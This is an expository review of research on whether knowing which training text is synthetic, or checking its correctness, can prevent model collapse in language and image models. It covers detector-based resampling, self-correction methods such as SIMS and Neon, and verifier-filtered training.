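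### Training on synthetic text alone

*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch without web text. Language models generated the training dataset, SYNTH, mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It has almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages and consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers, along with arithmetic, editing and creative writing. The aim was to teach the models facts, reasoning and how to answer questions in one stage, without later chat training.

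To test the effect of the data alone, the developers trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same design, one each on SYNTH, English Wikipedia and educational documents. They gave the other two models brief chat training so that they could answer test questions, but the SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. On open-ended tests, it came close to Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on far more data, but it did much worse than Qwen3-0.6B on tests of broad web knowledge.

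When the developers generated questions using a single large model with rotating instructions, the questions fell into a narrow range of phrasings and formats. To get more variety, they finetuned a separate model to write questions and randomly set properties such as difficulty, style and kind of user. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that the model trained on the data doesn't learn to answer everything confidently.

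They argue that basing the text on real articles and using many kinds of task limits model collapse. This is plausible, because the articles supply facts that the generator might otherwise lose. But they haven't tested the claim, because they didn't train a second generation of models on the first one's output. The recipe also depends on human text, both for the articles and for pretraining the models that wrote the data.

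### A learner that can't tell the sources apart

Most of the theory assumes that a model cannot distinguish real data from synthetic data. The fitted Gaussian has one mean and one variance for all its samples, and the regression models have one set of weights for both sources. Because the examples contain no information about which rule produced their labels, the regression model can do no better than average the rules. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes synthetic content on the web as "indistinguishable from real data".

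The floor in *Strong Model Collapse* depends on this assumption. If each example were reliably marked with its source, a model could learn a separate rule for each source. Its error on real data would be about σ²d/((1 − p)n), which keeps falling as the dataset grows. With a 10% synthetic share, the error would be only 11% higher than if all the data were real. Dohmatob and colleagues consider the case where the sources are known, but only to weight the data from each source differently when fitting a single rule.

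Unlike the regression model, language models usually have evidence in their activations of whether a person or a machine wrote a text. But a model may still fail to separate what it learns from each source. For example, translation systems trained on untagged back-translations handled human writing worse than those trained on tagged ones.

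## Can knowing which text is synthetic prevent model collapse?

In principle, a model that distinguished human from synthetic text could train on both and still write as if trained only on human text. No published experiment seems to have tested this using a model's own representation of where text came from. The closest evidence comes from methods that identify a text's origin using something outside the model, such as a separate detector. Some of these methods have helped in small experiments.

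### Writing from the human part of the mixture

Suppose that a phrase has a probability of 0.02 in human text and 0.002 in synthetic text, and that a model trains on an equal mixture. If nothing tells the model which kind of text it is writing, it gives the phrase a probability of

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.011

The phrase is now little more than half as common as in human text. If something in the context makes the model 90% certain that it is writing human text, the probability is

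0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0182

That preserves 91% of the human frequency. The benefit is larger when human text is scarce. If only a tenth of the training data is human, the model without a cue gives the phrase a probability of 0.0038, while the model that is 90% certain gives it 0.0182. But reaching 90% certainty then requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

In *Model non-collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025) calculate how much source labels help a simpler learner, which estimates how often each symbol in a fixed alphabet occurs. In every new batch of n symbols, a share α are real and the rest are generated from the learner's previous estimate. With labels, the learner can use only the nα real symbols. Without labels, it can subtract the synthetic symbols' expected contribution, but it then has to divide by α, which magnifies the random error. The resulting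 estimate is only as accurate as one from about nα² real symbols. If 10% of a million symbols are real, the learner has the equivalent of 100,000 real symbols with labels and about 10,000 without. If 1% are real, it has 10,000 with labels and about 100 without.

Labels reduce the error by at most a constant factor if the share of real data never falls below some fixed level, but their advantage can grow without limit if that share shrinks towards zero. In this model, a single symbol contains no clues about its source. A document usually does, so a language model trained without labels should fall somewhere between the labelled and unlabelled cases.

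Labels also let developers weight real and synthetic data differently. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), mixing new real data and synthetic data without weighting them is never the best choice, and can be extremely inefficient when synthetic data dominate. But a model trained on weighted data still learns one set of rules for both sources, so in the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, the error can't fall below a certain level unless the weight on flawed synthetic data falls towards zero.

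### Where the argument can fail

The argument requires a cue for human text when the model writes, and ordinary prompts don't include one. In chat models, the conversation format marks the reply as an assistant's, so the best prediction of what comes next is machine text. Developers could add a "human" tag or steer the activations away from the machine-text direction. But if that direction mostly encodes assistant style, steering would change the style without necessarily restoring rare facts or ideas.

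Another obstacle is that the model uses the same weights for synthetic and human text, so training on one can change what it predicts for the other. Tags largely prevented this in translation systems trained on machine-made inputs, but not in those trained on machine-made outputs, which are more like language models. Synthetic text can also use up the model's capacity, and tags may not fully prevent this, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with junk biographies.

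Finally, a model that represents human text well can still produce narrow output if the method of choosing tokens rules out unlikely ones. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos measured this effect in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). They finetuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on Wikipedia articles. In each round, they had the finetuned model continue human-written openings, then finetuned a fresh copy of the original model on the continuations. The table gives perplexity on human test text after nine rounds. Perplexity started at about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2.

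| How the model chose each token | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Sampling from the 50 most probable | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Sampling from the top 95% of probability | 49.0 | 21.8 |

Beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used in their main language experiment, did far more damage than any kind of random sampling. With full sampling, SmolLM2 hardly deteriorated over nine rounds, even without new human continuations. GPT-2's text, also with full sampling, became more varied than human text and largely incoherent, so restoring rare phrases would not have fixed it.

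### Resampling with a detector

Drayson and colleagues then mixed human and synthetic text without telling the training procedure which was which. They finetuned ModernBERT, a small model for classifying text, to estimate the probability q that a machine wrote each document. Its AUROC was 0.986 on familiar kinds of text and 0.943 on new domains with machine text from GPT-4. They used its estimates to draw a new training set in which a document's chance of selection was proportional to

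(1 − q)ᵇ

A larger exponent b strengthens the preference for human-looking text. With b = 2, a document with q = 0.2 is 16 times as likely to be chosen as one with q = 0.8. The researchers allowed at most ten copies of any document.

The experiments covered two sampling methods for each model and three mixtures of human and synthetic text. Compared with training on the whole mixture, resampling lowered the final perplexity in all 12 cases, by 26% in one and by 1.5% to 7.4% in the others. Results on other measures were less consistent. For SmolLM2, the similarity of the generated text to human text fell in three of six cases.

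When half of the documents were human-written, training on the resampled data worked better than training on the human documents alone. The researchers take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable. But the resampled training set was 1.5 times the size of the whole mixture, so the model trained on it probably saw about three times as many examples as the human-only model. Some of the advantage may come from this extra training.

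This is the best evidence so far that information about origin can limit collapse in language models, but the information came from a separate network, ModernBERT. The models being trained may not have used any representation of the text's origin they had. Quaremba and colleagues' probes detect machine-generated text from a language model's activations, so a researcher could replace ModernBERT with a probe on the model being trained. That would show whether the model's own representation is accurate enough to select data, but not whether the model uses it without the probe.

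A researcher could test this by training two lines of models over several generations, starting from the same unlabelled mixture. Models in one line would write normally, and models in the other would write with their activations steered towards human text. Each model's output would go into the training set for the next model in its line. If the argument is right, rare human phrases should survive longer in the steered line. A third line, steered along an unrelated direction, would show whether any disturbance to the activations has the same effect.

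### Screening a collection before training

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections of text instead of single documents. It measures the variety of a collection's vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models differ in the probability they assign to each document. The score is the collection's distance from a sample of clean text on these three measures, adjusted for how they vary together.

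In a test with hand-written repetitive text, vocabulary alone tracked the share of contamination slightly better than the full score did, with rank correlations of 0.97 versus 0.93. This is unsurprising, because vocabulary measures detect repetition. Fluent machine text would be a harder test of the other two measures.

The false alarm rate depended on how the researchers set the threshold. A simple method flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic text when the target was 5%. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in every domain. However, the text in every domain except computer code was made from templates, not taken from real documents.

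Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing text suspected of being synthetic improved a model. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% synthetic, removed increasing amounts of the collection, and finetuned a small model on the rest. With nothing removed, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the test and seven in the other, so there was no damage to repair. Recall stayed level until they had removed 60% of the collection. At 75%, it fell to six facts and five, because they were deleting the documents that contained the facts. They did not test repeated training, so *SynthSentry* might be useful for screening but has not yet been shown to prevent collapse.

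### Moving away from the model's own output

Another group of methods deliberately trains a model on its own output and then moves it in the opposite direction. The developers generate the samples themselves, so they know for certain where they came from. Most of the evidence comes from image generators.

Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, introduced a method called SIMS. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. SIMS finetunes a second copy of the model on the first one's images. At each step of generation, it then calculates

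combined prediction = original + ω × (original − second copy)

where ω sets the strength of the correction. On one large image collection, finetuning on its own output raised the model's Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 2.56 to 6.07. SIMS used the same synthetic images to lower it to 1.73. It runs two networks, so it takes about twice as much computation to make each image.

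The researchers also ran SIMS for 100 generations on points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Every generation trained on the same 1,000 real points plus synthetic ones from the previous model. With 125 synthetic points, the error settled at 1.71 times its initial level under ordinary training and almost exactly at its initial level with SIMS. With 1,000 synthetic points, it settled at 6.69 times its initial level under ordinary training and 1.20 times with SIMS. SIMS therefore prevented deterioration only when synthetic data were a small part of the mixture, but it still greatly reduced the deterioration when they were half.

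Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, apply the correction to the weights instead:

new weights = original + w × (original − weights after self-training)

If self-training moves one weight from 5 to 4, then with w = 1 the method moves it from 5 to 6. This produces a single model that takes no more computation to run than the original. *Neon* lowered the FID of one strong image generator from 1.28 to 1.02, and finding the correction took 0.36% as much computation as the original training.

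Training a model on its own samples, drawn at a temperature of 1, doesn't move its weights in any direction on average. But image generators usually sample in ways that favour probable images, so training on those samples concentrates the model's output further. Moving the weights in the opposite direction shifts probability back to the kinds of image the model produces too rarely. In one test, this made the generated images cover more of the variety in the real ones, but fewer of them looked realistic. Using corrupted real photographs instead of the synthetic images brought no improvement, which suggests that the benefit comes from the model's own biases and not from poor data in general.

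The theory also predicts when *Neon* should fail. If a model samples at a temperature above 1, its output contains too much unlikely text, so ordinary self-training should improve the model and the reverse step should make it worse. This could partly explain why the small Qwen model improved after training on its own high-temperature text.

*A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) describes a version that leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small added component on that model's samples. None of these methods has yet been shown to prevent collapse in text. Some of the generators that *Neon* improved produce images one token at a time, much as language models produce text, so a test on text would be a natural next step.

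### Does source information pick better synthetic text?

Armstrong tested whether source information helps when every candidate for training is synthetic. A Qwen model with three billion parameters wrote 160 passages about financial risk, a selection rule kept 80 of them, and the model trained on those. This process ran three times. One of the two main rules used provenance, keeping the passages that were hardest for a source classifier to assign to one source. The other used predictability as a proxy for quality, keeping the passages that were most predictable to a separate language model.

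Performance on human text got worse at almost the same rate under both rules and under random selection. Perplexity rose by an average of 7.37 points per round with the provenance rule, 7.54 with the predictability rule and 7.39 with random selection. The two rules had similar results even though they shared fewer than half of their chosen passages.

The experiment was too small to show that the rules work equally well. With five runs of each rule, the true difference had to be about 1.5 points per round for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.8 points in favour of the predictability rule to 1.3 in favour of provenance. Armstrong concludes that neither score has been shown to be enough to predict how training on a passage will affect later models.

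The result doesn't contradict Drayson and colleagues, whose detector could find human documents in a mixture of human and synthetic text. Armstrong's classifier had only synthetic documents to choose from, and it had never been trained on text from the model that wrote them. Predictability is also a questionable proxy for quality here, because choosing the most predictable text would tend to remove the rare material that models lose first as they collapse.

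### Checking the text instead of its source

A developer can also check whether a text is correct, regardless of where it came from. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which a verifier, either a person or another model, first accepts or rejects each synthetic example. It proves for linear regression that repeated training on the accepted examples pulls the model towards what the verifier treats as correct. Without a verifier, more synthetic data can limit the accumulation of random errors, but it doesn't move the model towards a better answer.

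Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10, a verifier estimates it as 11, and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 9.5, 10.25 and 10.63, and then toward 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises toward 1. A biased verifier can therefore improve the model at first and later make it worse. A stricter verifier moves the model to the same end point sooner.

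The researchers found similar early gains in an image generator that they first trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output. After 40 rounds, the FID was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. The images degraded severely without the verifier, and progress stopped early or reversed with weaker verifiers.

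The researchers had trained that verifier to tell real images from synthetic ones, so it was itself a detector of origin. It differs from Drayson and colleagues' detector mainly in that the researchers used it to rank synthetic images. Checking quality and checking origin are therefore less distinct than they seem.

Yi and colleagues had a small language model write news summaries and trained it on the eighth that shared the most words with human-written ones. This filter did not use the text's origin. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained without filtering made no meaningful progress. The summaries were easy to check because the researchers already had a human-written summary of every article.

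*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also combines verification with a choice of what to generate. In its experiments, training on accumulated synthetic questions made a Llama model better at some skills it already had and worse at some weak ones, such as algebra. The paper's method, KITE, has the model write questions about its weak skills. KITE keeps the questions on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately, and a stronger model then checks the answers. The table gives average scores on four reasoning tests.

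| Training | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 59.5 |
| Human data | 71.9 | 60.7 |
| Self-Instruct, a standard way to generate questions | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| KITE | 72.9 | 61.5 |

All the synthetic methods used the same answer checker, and even Self-Instruct did slightly better than no training. Checking the answers may have been enough to prevent an overall decline, and the choice of questions may have added roughly another 1.5 points. But the stronger model also supplied outside knowledge, so the smaller models' improvement did not come entirely from their own output.

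A verifier can also be a filter trained on labelled examples of good and bad data. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter can prevent collapse under certain conditions, and tests it on simple distributions rather than language.

### Origin or correctness?

Checking correctness and favouring human text protect against different losses. The phrase in the earlier example has a probability of 0.02 in human text and 0.002 in synthetic text. If sentences with the phrase are no more likely to be correct than sentences without it, a verifier that checks only correctness will accept both at the same rate, and the phrase will stay ten times too rare. A filter that favours human text would make the phrase more common again, but it would also keep false claims made by people and discard correct proofs written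 by models.

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, there is stronger evidence for verifying text than for filtering it by origin. Verification can also improve a model beyond its original human data, because the verifier adds information, while an origin filter mostly changes how much weight existing text gets. Essays, fiction and conversation often have no correct answer to check, and a verifier that rewards one idea of quality may narrow the output. In the handwriting experiment, Yi and colleagues suspected that their verifier rejected too many hard-to-generate digits. Knowing the source is more useful for essays, fiction and conversation, because human text is the best available sample of the variety that developers want to keep.

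None of these studies uses the same data to compare selecting text by its origin with checking whether it is correct. Until one does, the most sensible policy is probably to keep text that is reliably human for its variety, and to add synthetic text where someone can check it. Neither step requires the model to represent where its training text came from. Such a representation would matter most for unlabelled prose from the web, where developers often have no trustworthy record of the source and no answer to check.
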